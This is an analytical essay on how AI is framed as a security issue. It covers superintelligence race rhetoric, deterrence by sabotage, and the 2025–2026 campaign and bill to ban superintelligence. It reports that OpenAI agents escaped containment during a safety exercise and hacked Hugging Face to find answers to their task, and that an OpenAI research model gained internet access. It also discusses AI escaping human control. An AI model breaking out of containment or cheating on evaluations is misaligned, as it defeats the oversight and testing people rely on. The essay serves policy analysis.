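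One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation to build it, and presents no evidence of a Chinese race. China's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its target was an industry worth about a trillion yuan, which suggests ordinary industrial ambition. But a 2017 plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in late 2024, since they could have changed course in private. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but it later emerged that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens.

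In their recommendation, the commissioners proposed an extraordinary measure but hardly described a threat, which is the opposite of the extinction statement's defect. The recommendation relies on the name "Manhattan Project" to convey a sense of emergency.

It is hard to establish how much Aschenbrenner influenced the commissioners. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which favours a more secure national effort, traces the idea to years of discussion in Silicon Valley and credits his "influential manifesto" with bringing it into the mainstream. That is plausible, but it comes from people who shared his main concern, and the order of events proves little. The phrase certainly spread. In March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence*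 (2025).

### Deterrence by sabotage

That same month, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would backfire. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the earlier AI commission; and Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, had recently won a defence contract. They predicted that China would respond while the United States was building superintelligence in a desert compound that satellites could see. They also expected the project to need many Chinese nationals on its staff.

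Their alternative starts with a state whose rival is pulling ahead in AI. The rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, the state has a reason to sabotage the project, by quietly corrupting a model's training or, in the extreme case, by attacking the data centre. If every major power expects this, none should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

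The strategy also aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to make more chips in the United States. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, summarised the proposal as deterrence, transparency and international cooperation, although the cooperation would rest on threats.

| | *Situational Awareness* | The China commission | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
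|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | China gets superintelligence first | The United States loses its lead | A state bids for dominance, terrorists misuse AI, or people lose control of it |
| Who needs protection | The United States and the "free world" | The United States | States, and through them humanity |
| Main remedy | A government-led project with allies | A government-funded race to AGI | Threats of sabotage, with controls on chips and models |
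| When to hold back | Once the lead is large enough | No mention in the recommendation | Whenever going further would provoke an attack |

In 2023 Hendrycks had called AI risk a "global priority". He and his co-authors now viewed it through what they called a national security lens, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm promoted their paper as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership, and to guarantee a beneficial global future". Hendrycks may not have changed his mind about the danger. The three men write that people would probably lose control if they let AI systems take over AI research at full speed. They add that a government afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton, before the first atomic test, would not tolerate more than three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere.

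Their scheme combines the two kinds of securitisation that Sears treats as competing. Its aim is mutual restraint, but each state holds back only out of fear of its rivals. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences worked in a similar way, but the parties did not threaten to attack each other's laboratories.

The scheme also requires intelligence agencies to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants doubted that even inspectors could make such a judgement about atomic plants, and spies would know less than inspectors. It is also uncertain whether states would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

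### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Both the strategy and Aschenbrenner's essay assumed that national security agencies were bound to take over advanced AI. A week after the strategy appeared, Leicht objected to this assumption in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean any transfer of control over AI from civilian and commercial hands to those agencies. This is closer to securitisation through practice than to Wæver's speech act, but Leicht argues that speech can help bring the transfer about. When influential people predict it, others rewrite their proposals to fit the expected future. Money and attention follow, and the transfer then happens partly because people prepared for it.

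Leicht thinks several groups could gain from the prediction. Large AI companies could become defence contractors that are hard for newcomers to displace, and existing contractors could attract investors. Safety advocates could reach a Republican government that had little interest in regulating AI as a commercial product but might want to secure it as a strategic one. This last motive would explain Hendrycks's change of language well, although Leicht does not attribute it to him by name. Hendrycks could also have had this motive and still meant what he said.

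In March 2025 there was little sign that the prophecy was coming true. Leicht found that American defence spending on AI was small and saw no evidence that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying huge numbers of chips. When Donald Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in computing for OpenAI, he spoke mostly about civilian benefits and risks. China's government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than weapons manufacturers. Leicht also expected resistance from Trump's supporters in the technology industry, who wanted the government to spend less and leave companies alone.

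A later review, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reaches a similar verdict on *Situational Awareness*. It finds that the essay's forecasts about computing and energy held up better than those about politics, and that commercial deals and looser export controls ran counter to the tight security Aschenbrenner expected. His deadline for the government project has not yet passed, but the record so far counts against both the claim that a government takeover was inevitable and the claim that the essay could bring one about. If either were true, there should be more signs of a takeover by now.

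Leicht complained that policy researchers had moved from asking whether to securitise AI to asking how. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is an example of the second kind. It plans for the possibility of the American government taking direct control of AGI development, but one of its priorities is to keep the option of abandoning rapid development if the project can't proceed safely. Such planning may make a government project seem more normal, but if one is coming anyway, someone needs to have worked out beforehand how to slow or stop it.

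### Obstacle or stepping stone

The main disagreement is over whether national securitisation blocks humanity securitisation or can lead to it. Sears's theory and the critique of Aschenbrenner suggest that it blocks humanity securitisation. Once officials define safety as being ahead, they see a moratorium as surrender and a joint international project as giving secrets to the enemy. Secrecy also pushes out the people most likely to object, as it did with many of the atomic scientists.

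*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* contains the best case for the opposite view. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells borrow Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative links among securitisations at different levels. A link is positive when governments agree on the threat and on what needs protection, so that each one's measures help the others, and negative when governments treat one another as the threat.

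Limits on AI models' biological capabilities and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders are both positive links in this sense. Governments also share an interest in remaining the only bodies able to use force on a large scale, which AI could threaten by arming private groups or escaping control. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that mobilising one state's agencies is easier than starting with a worldwide agreement. They see the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

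Protecting model weights, another of their examples, could help everyone against terrorists but could also help one country win the race. Aschenbrenner wanted the same measure, partly to preserve a lead that the United States would use to reach superintelligence first.

The positive examples mostly concern misuse by people whom no government wants to help. They are less useful for the central problem of stopping the development of superintelligence, because each great power would have to give up something it wants, whereas none loses much by denying bioweapons to a cult. National securitisation is therefore more likely to help macrosecuritisation if officials fear what superintelligence might do, and to hinder it if they mainly fear that someone else will own the technology.

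The risk of losing control of AI could move officials from fear of falling behind to fear of the technology itself. An American official in 1946 had no reason to worry that a Soviet bomb would escape Soviet control and threaten both countries. A Chinese AI that escaped control would endanger the United States too, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. Hendrycks and colleagues build on this reasoning, while Aschenbrenner expects the fear of falling behind to outweigh it.

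### Speeches and incentives

This debate may give too much weight to words. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses can't change the military race because armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues more broadly, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, that superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who isn't developing it. If so, rivals would feel threatened even without Aschenbrenner's writing.

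Companies also have a commercial incentive to keep developing AI without government encouragement because, as Leicht notes, they get to more advanced AI by building products that people will pay for. They were competing hard before the China commission proposed its programme, and would probably have continued without the proposal.

Companies also use the language of rivalry for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples, including Sam Altman's warning that the United States "has got to lead in A.I." and Google's description of a "global AI competition" whose outcome policy will decide. Amazon said in a submission to the government that open markets and "technological dynamism" would best serve national security. Here the material interest came first and the security argument helped to defend it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that security talk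 started the race.

Incentives still leave governments a choice of response. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its own alarming forecast of AI development, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Its researchers agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is coming and that the world is not ready, but they want to slow down. The missile gap also shows that states can race against an opponent who is far behind if they believe a false account of that opponent's strength. Rhetoric probably has little effect on whether companies build more powerful AI, and somewhat more effect on whether a government takes over the work, keeps it secret or considers negotiating with a rival.

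*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) suggests that this effect depends on whether an AI system is commercial or built by a state for its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Max draws on a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things remote from them. Engineers and customers work with commercial models every day, so they can compare an official's warning with their own experience. Hardly anyone has seen a rival's secret military system, so claims about it meet little resistance. Max therefore expects cooperation on commercial standards to continue alongside an unregulated military competition.

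Max offers this as a theory to test, and the extinction statement does not fit it well. Many of the statement's signatories worked with commercial models every day and were more alarmed than most people, perhaps because they were thinking about systems that nobody had used yet. As Max acknowledges, the American chip controls of October 2022 also show that a government can securitise a commercial industry. This is easier when AI comes closer to offering a decisive military advantage, security agencies gain control over who may see the work, and rivalry between states is already intense.

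The condition about access matters for Aschenbrenner's plan because few outsiders could check what officials said about the technology or about China's progress if the government moved the leading researchers to a secure site. Max describes a loop in which treating AI as a contest for survival produces secrecy and distrust, which then make the contest look real.

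## The campaign to ban superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

A campaign to stop the AI race grew from an open letter into a bill before Congress, while American officials talked about winning that race. The campaign began with the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. By early December 2026 a US senator had called AI a national emergency, but Congress had not voted on a ban.

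### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. In one sentence, its signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until the technology has "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

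The 2023 extinction statement named a threat but proposed no measure. The superintelligence statement calls for a ban in its main sentence and describes the threat in a preamble, where "potential human extinction" comes last in a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. Someone worried only about jobs could sign it, as with the pause letter. The ban is clearly an extraordinary measure, since it would stop companies from pursuing one of their stated goals. The signatories don't name an audience, but the demand is implicitly addressed to governments, since only they can prohibit such work.

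Unlike the pause letter, which asked for six months, the conditions set no end date. They also don't specify who decides when scientists agree, how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows, or whether a poll or a vote would measure public support. Researchers disagree so much about the danger that the consensus condition alone would probably keep a ban in force for many years.

In its press release, the Future of Life Institute contrasted superintelligence with useful AI tools, so people who liked existing products could also sign. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The heads of OpenAI,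 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the extinction statement, were not among the original signatories. In Roe's terms, the signatories provided moral support, and none of them could impose a ban.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026 the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Anthropic disclosed a similar breakout within about a week of OpenAI's, and both companies paused some evaluations, according to PBS.

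On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. They wanted an international framework because no company could realistically slow down alone. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The petition is closer to riskification than to a securitising move, because the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but did not yet ask them to do so.

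On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* quotes his claim that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

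Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, a personal judgement rather than a company forecast. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so nearly all of that danger would have to come from later ones. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

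Critics had suspected the executives who signed the extinction statement of advertising their products. That charge is harder to make against Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Hubinger still worked there, but his admission that the company has no plan is hard to read as advertising.

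Coxon's announcement drew more than 110 million views within about a day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that readers were shocked to learn that researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. The claim about danger spread much further than any proposal for dealing with it. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that a British Cabinet Office spokesperson responded by saying of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". This was the same kind of moral support that politicians gave in 2023.

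In his essay of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio addressed his proposal to the companies' staff, who can't forbid anything but can withdraw their labour. If enough of them left, a company might have to slow down without any new law. It might instead carry on with fewer people like Hubinger, who are willing to contradict it in public.

### From a letter to a bill

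Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had been using such warnings to support legislation since the spring. His draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It opens with warnings from experts and industry leaders, and cites both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, though neither had persuaded Congress.

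In August Sanders wrote to Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause development "in the interest of humanity" and warning that senators would act if the companies did not. In the letter, which Common Dreams quotes, he reminded them that their companies had promised to stop under certain conditions. Like the signatories of the pause letter, he appealed to the companies first and treated government as the fallback.

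On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they presented in full on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main provisions:

- a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place
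- up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the law, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a national policy of seeking international agreements, and using tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world

The bill's sponsors compare its prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The pause is temporary, but the ban on superintelligence is permanent, whereas the 2025 statement gave conditions for lifting the ban it proposed. The bill also covers more systems than the statement, since its definition includes AI that merely matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

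The sponsors did not entirely agree on whom they were protecting. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders speaks of "the future of humanity" and Casar of "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". The bill suggests fairly strongly that they meant to protect humanity as a whole. It would restrict American companies before any foreign government had agreed to do the same, so its sponsors were willing to accept a possible national disadvantage for the sake of everyone's safety.

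Sanders also blamed the danger on "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", whereas warnings about a physical threat to everyone usually don't single out anyone to blame. This suited his supporters, though it probably made the bill less attractive to Republicans who shared the worry about extinction. Some people in the industry still backed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among its supporters.

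#### Objections to the bill

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Calling the ban unilateral is only partly fair, since the bill would make a worldwide ban American policy. Still, the United States would have to stop first and negotiate afterwards, which neither Baruch nor Gromyko would accept for his own country in 1946.

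Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies were already using. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" it. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that current models could already automate such research.

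This reading of the text is sound. Whether it is an objection depends on how dangerous the most advanced systems are, because the sponsors want to stop them. But legislators may be less willing to ban a product their constituents use at work than a machine that does not yet exist. Casar seems to have recognised this, and in November he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

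#### What a bill proves

A bill is stronger evidence that a warning has entered politics than an open letter is. Its sponsors have to define what they want to forbid, choose penalties and put the request to a body that can grant it. If legislators refuse, people can usually see it, whereas a politician can praise a letter and do nothing. Sponsors also risk losing votes and donations.

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills, and very few become law. Having two sponsors shows only that two legislators accept the bill's claim. For the enabling audience to accept it, both chambers would have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override a veto. Until then, introducing the bill is part of the securitising move.

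According to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not moved by 2 December 2026 since going to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The Democrats had won both chambers in November, and Sanders planned to bring the bill back when the new Congress met in January. He was due to lead a different committee, on health, education and labour, where he could hold hearings about AI that would give the warning a better platform but not a mandate.

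### An emergency without emergency powers

Sanders addressed the Senate that same day. He said there was "a real possibility" of AI escaping human control and endangering "the very existence of humanity". He said this made AI a national emergency and that Congress had to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Curi (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*, notes that Sanders relied on Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies. Sanders also cited Alexandr Wang, who had proposed deterrence by sabotage in 2025 before becoming Meta's chief AI officer. Wang now found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement.

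Sanders's speech contains almost every element of the Copenhagen School's security plot. But under American law only a president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech activated no emergency powers. Austin gives a similar example, in which a passer-by smashes a bottle against a ship and announces its name, but has not named it because he lacks the authority. The speech was still valid as a demand to Congress, which can pass the law Sanders asked for.

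*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes arguments milder than its headline. Sanders compared AI with an unsafe toy and a restaurant that makes its customers sick, both of which the authorities would investigate or shut down. He admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Corry would place this precautionary language under risk, although the ban it supports goes well beyond precaution.

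The first four questions give these results for the campaign.

| Step | 1. Threat to survival? | 2. Humanity as referent object? | 3. Extraordinary measures and a way out? | 4. Standing, and an audience able to grant them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | In the preamble, among other dangers | Yes | Yes, a ban with two conditions | Standing, with governments implied |
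| Coxon and Hubinger, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in the claims that spread | Standing, but a public audience |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, with Americans singled out at times | Yes, a ban, a pause and treaties | Yes, Congress |
| Bengio's call to leave, October 2026 | Yes, in his wider warnings | Yes | A walkout, with no state measure | Standing, but an audience of employees |
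| Sanders's speech, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, those in the bill | Yes, Congress |

The bill and the speech were the clearest macrosecuritising moves any American legislator had made about AI by that date. Neither had won formal acceptance by 5 December 2026, so the answer to the fifth question was "not yet" and the answer to the sixth was "no".

### Voters and the risk of extinction

The public was more receptive than Congress. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent agreed with its position and 5 per cent supported the status quo, figures that Zvi Mowshowitz repeats in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The poll deserves some caution because the institute was an organiser, but other polls also suggest that the public was receptive. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate"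 risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

People who believe in a risk do not necessarily want a ban. In November 2026, voters approved 46 of 47 local and state measures to restrict data centres, but this does not show that they feared extinction, because people can also oppose a data centre for its electricity use or its effect on their town. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans did not want one in their area, but they might not mind one elsewhere.

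Still, elections can turn moral support into formal support, because they change who is in the enabling audience. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Those candidates had not necessarily promised to vote for a ban, and the president, who would have to sign one, was not on the ballot.

### The president's answers

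Donald Trump's public position on AI varied that autumn. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

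Between September and November, Trump went from denying the threat to admitting a vaguer one but rejecting the remedy. In Sears's terms, the obstacle in September was Trump's belief that the danger was not real. By November it was partly the balance of power, since the condition he attached to guardrails was about China. Persuading him that AI is dangerous would therefore not have been enough to win his support for a ban.

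#### A task force under the intelligence chief

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. The director oversees agencies that mainly monitor foreign governments and other threats to the United States. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that an office's mandate shapes how it treats AI. If they are right, the choice of Clayton points towards national securitisation.

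Intelligence agencies also watch for dangers that don't come from governments, and a treaty on superintelligence would rely on them to detect secret projects, much as satellites helped to check compliance with Cold War arms treaties. Some of their leaders seem to fear the technology itself. In his August letter, Sanders quoted the head of the CIA calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" and "almost like a doomsday device", though nuclear comparisons have been used to justify arsenals as well as treaties.

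The task force's instructions would be better evidence than its leadership of which kind of securitisation it serves. If it mainly measures how far China is behind, it serves national securitisation. If it looks for signs that any country's AI is escaping control and shares what it finds with rival countries, the label "humanity securitisation" would be reasonable. Either way, creating a task force is an ordinary act of government that needs no emergency powers.

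### Three milder proposals in Congress

Other legislators were working on less drastic measures. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law as of 4 December 2026.

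| Proposal | Main feature | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator with power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A model could already be dangerous inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

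These proposals treat AI somewhat as governments treat medicines or aircraft, so they are mostly riskification. The power to limit how fast capabilities grow is an exception, because governments do not normally tell an industry to improve its products more slowly. The SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer.

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This was a high standard of proof, given that Anthropic's head of alignment research had just put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent.

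For supporters of a ban, the milder proposals are progress, but they also compete with a ban. A legislator who wants to respond to Coxon's warning can vote for evaluations and feel that they have dealt with it. When people asked for a pause in 2023, governments similarly responded with testing institutes.

### OpenAI stops training for eleven days

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August.

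Companies had argued since 2023 that none of them could stop alone. OpenAI did stop alone, at least briefly, while its rivals were free to continue. But it stopped to deal with a particular fault and resumed once it had new safeguards. A company can also more easily stop for eleven days than for six months or indefinitely.

Whether OpenAI's pause was securitisation depends on the test. It arguably passes Floyd's, since OpenAI changed its behaviour and cited a threat as the reason. It fails Salter's, because a company needs no new powers to stop its own work. Sears would not count the pause as a response, because it did not come from a state.

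It also matters that OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. A state-imposed pause would have taken that choice away and could have covered its competitors. OpenAI seems to accept that a company's own pauses may not always be enough. In a comment on the employees' petition, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the company wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

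### Beijing and the United Nations

Sanders and Casar's bill would need China's cooperation to work worldwide. In April 2026, Sanders called for working with China on AI safety, and the next month the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to start an official dialogue. When officials met in July, they spent at least part of the discussion on competition. Reuters reported that the Chinese side defended distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

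On 16 October China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, giving the prevention of misuse as one of its aims. The American bill lists export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad, but the Chinese government has long seen American controls as an attempt to contain China. The ban would also depend on international agreements, which the export controls could make harder to reach.

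Chinese officials describe AI safety as a "global public good". In Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University reads this phrase as both an appeal for cooperation and a challenge to Western dominance. The scholar argues that even survival can't unite humanity because governments compete to define AI risk in ways that suit their own industries and institutions, and proposes letting different systems of governance coexist and prove themselves in practice.

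That may suit chatbots and privacy, where countries can live with different rules, but it would not suit superintelligence if the danger is what Hubinger fears. One country that allowed it would then endanger all the others. The competition over definitions also does not explain Trump's "hoax" remark, which denied the risk instead of redefining it. As of 5 December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed a joint ban on superintelligence to the other.

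The United Nations had not banned superintelligence, but in August 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body can stop a company or a state from building an AI system.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. *The Science Diplomat* reported that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The rules would not cover superintelligence. AI researchers had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2015.

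## Whether AI should be treated as an emergency at all

After Sanders called AI a national emergency, people mostly argued over whether the danger was real. Securitisation scholars add that emergency treatment could make matters worse even if the danger is real, and several expect that it would.

### Wæver's case against emergencies

Wæver warns that the people who run a state decide what counts as a security problem and what they may do about it, so opposing them is like playing against someone who can change the rules at any time. He sees no reliable way to stop them from using this power for their own ends. A president with this power over AI could choose which laboratories may work, decide when the danger had passed, and keep the laboratories' results secret, so scientists who disagreed would have to argue without seeing the evidence.

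Wæver also denies that security and insecurity are opposites. In his terms, people with a security problem are secure if they have a response to it and insecure if they don't. Either way they live under a threat, so he would rather move the matter out of security altogether. This is a serious point if the danger from AI lasts a long time, because an emergency declared over it would have no natural end. Many people picture superintelligence as a single dangerous period, after which humanity is safe if the machine has the right goals. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* cites Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung, who doubt this and think alignment may be a long and messy effort, "less like curing polio than curing all disease".

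*AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that exaggerated fears of cyber war pushed governments towards deterrence. It warns that treating AI as a security matter too early could lead to the same needless escalation.

The weak point in Wæver's argument is the assumption that issues taken out of security will be decided through politics. With AI, companies currently make many of those decisions. OpenAI, for example, both began and ended its eleven-day pause in 2026 on its own decision. "Less security" could therefore mean more decisions of this kind and no more public argument than before. Wæver's clearest example of the abuse of security was communist Eastern Europe, where no court or opposition party could restrain the government. That situation differs from one in which a legislature grants emergency powers for six months and judges can strike them down. E-International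 Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* reports a related criticism that the Copenhagen School dismisses security in the abstract, and that this dismissal is only as good as the school's theory of how security works in practice.

Climate policy offers only weak support for Wæver. E-International Relations' essay on climate governance argues that security language turned climate change into a matter of state politics and national interest, which hindered joint action. But governments have taken so few emergency measures on climate that these can hardly be the main reason for slow progress.

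### Who would speak for humanity?

Sears, who wanted security policy to protect humankind, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wæver's. National security policy protects a state, usually from other states. Human security, which the United Nations promoted in the 1990s, protects individuals from harms such as hunger and violence. Sears argued in 2020 that neither is suited to threats that face everyone, and that thinking in national terms could make those threats worse. For example, a government that builds a dangerous machine to protect itself from a neighbour makes everyone less safe, even though it is following the logic of national security.

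In another paper, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears gave a reason for urgency. The technical ability to destroy a civilisation may grow faster than the political ability to restrain it. Sears suggested that this might even explain why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Nobody can test that explanation on other planets, but nuclear weapons are an example of the gap. The atomic bomb took about three years to build, and after more than eighty years governments have still not agreed on how to get rid of it.

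Hobson and Corry ask who would protect humanity. Humanity has no elections and no office that could issue orders on its behalf, so whoever defines it and chooses how to keep it safe acts as its sovereign. In the past, people who spoke for humanity or civilisation have excluded those they called savages, and states have justified wars as a defence of human life. Hobson and Corry fear rule by "a global security elite" that works inside the existing hierarchy of states and presents its own interests as everyone's.

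Hobson and Corry also doubt that anyone can separate the idea of security from the nation state and keep only its good parts. Their example is a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom on what might follow if a future invention made it easy for small groups to destroy civilisation. Bostrom considers measures including global surveillance and policing that acts before anyone commits a crime. In Hobson and Corry's view, an uncritical embrace of security leads to such measures.

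The likely spokesmen on AI are two governments, a few companies and some scientists, most of them in rich countries. If the United States and China agreed to halt advanced AI, the halt would also bind Brazil and Nigeria, whose citizens might have hoped for new medicines from the technology and would have had no vote on the decision.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar complaint about the researchers who study extinction. Most of the field is based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and depends on very rich donors. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, the best known in the field, includes a permanent failure to reach the highest level of technology as well as extinction. A fair and peaceful world that lasted a billion years without much technical progress would therefore qualify, though few people know that researchers want to protect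 them from such an outcome. On a strict reading, even a permanent ban on superintelligence could count as the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" for the chance that a remedy does more harm than good, and they want citizens' panels and other democratic methods to help decide which risks are worth taking.

This criticism has less force when the warning is about people dying, because people don't need a theory of the far future to object to being killed. The campaign of 2025 and 2026 was also more democratic than the field that Cremer and Kemp describe, since elected politicians wrote its bill and the Statement on Superintelligence made public support a condition for lifting the ban. If nobody speaks for humanity, the same companies and great powers will still decide its future, with even less obligation to explain themselves.

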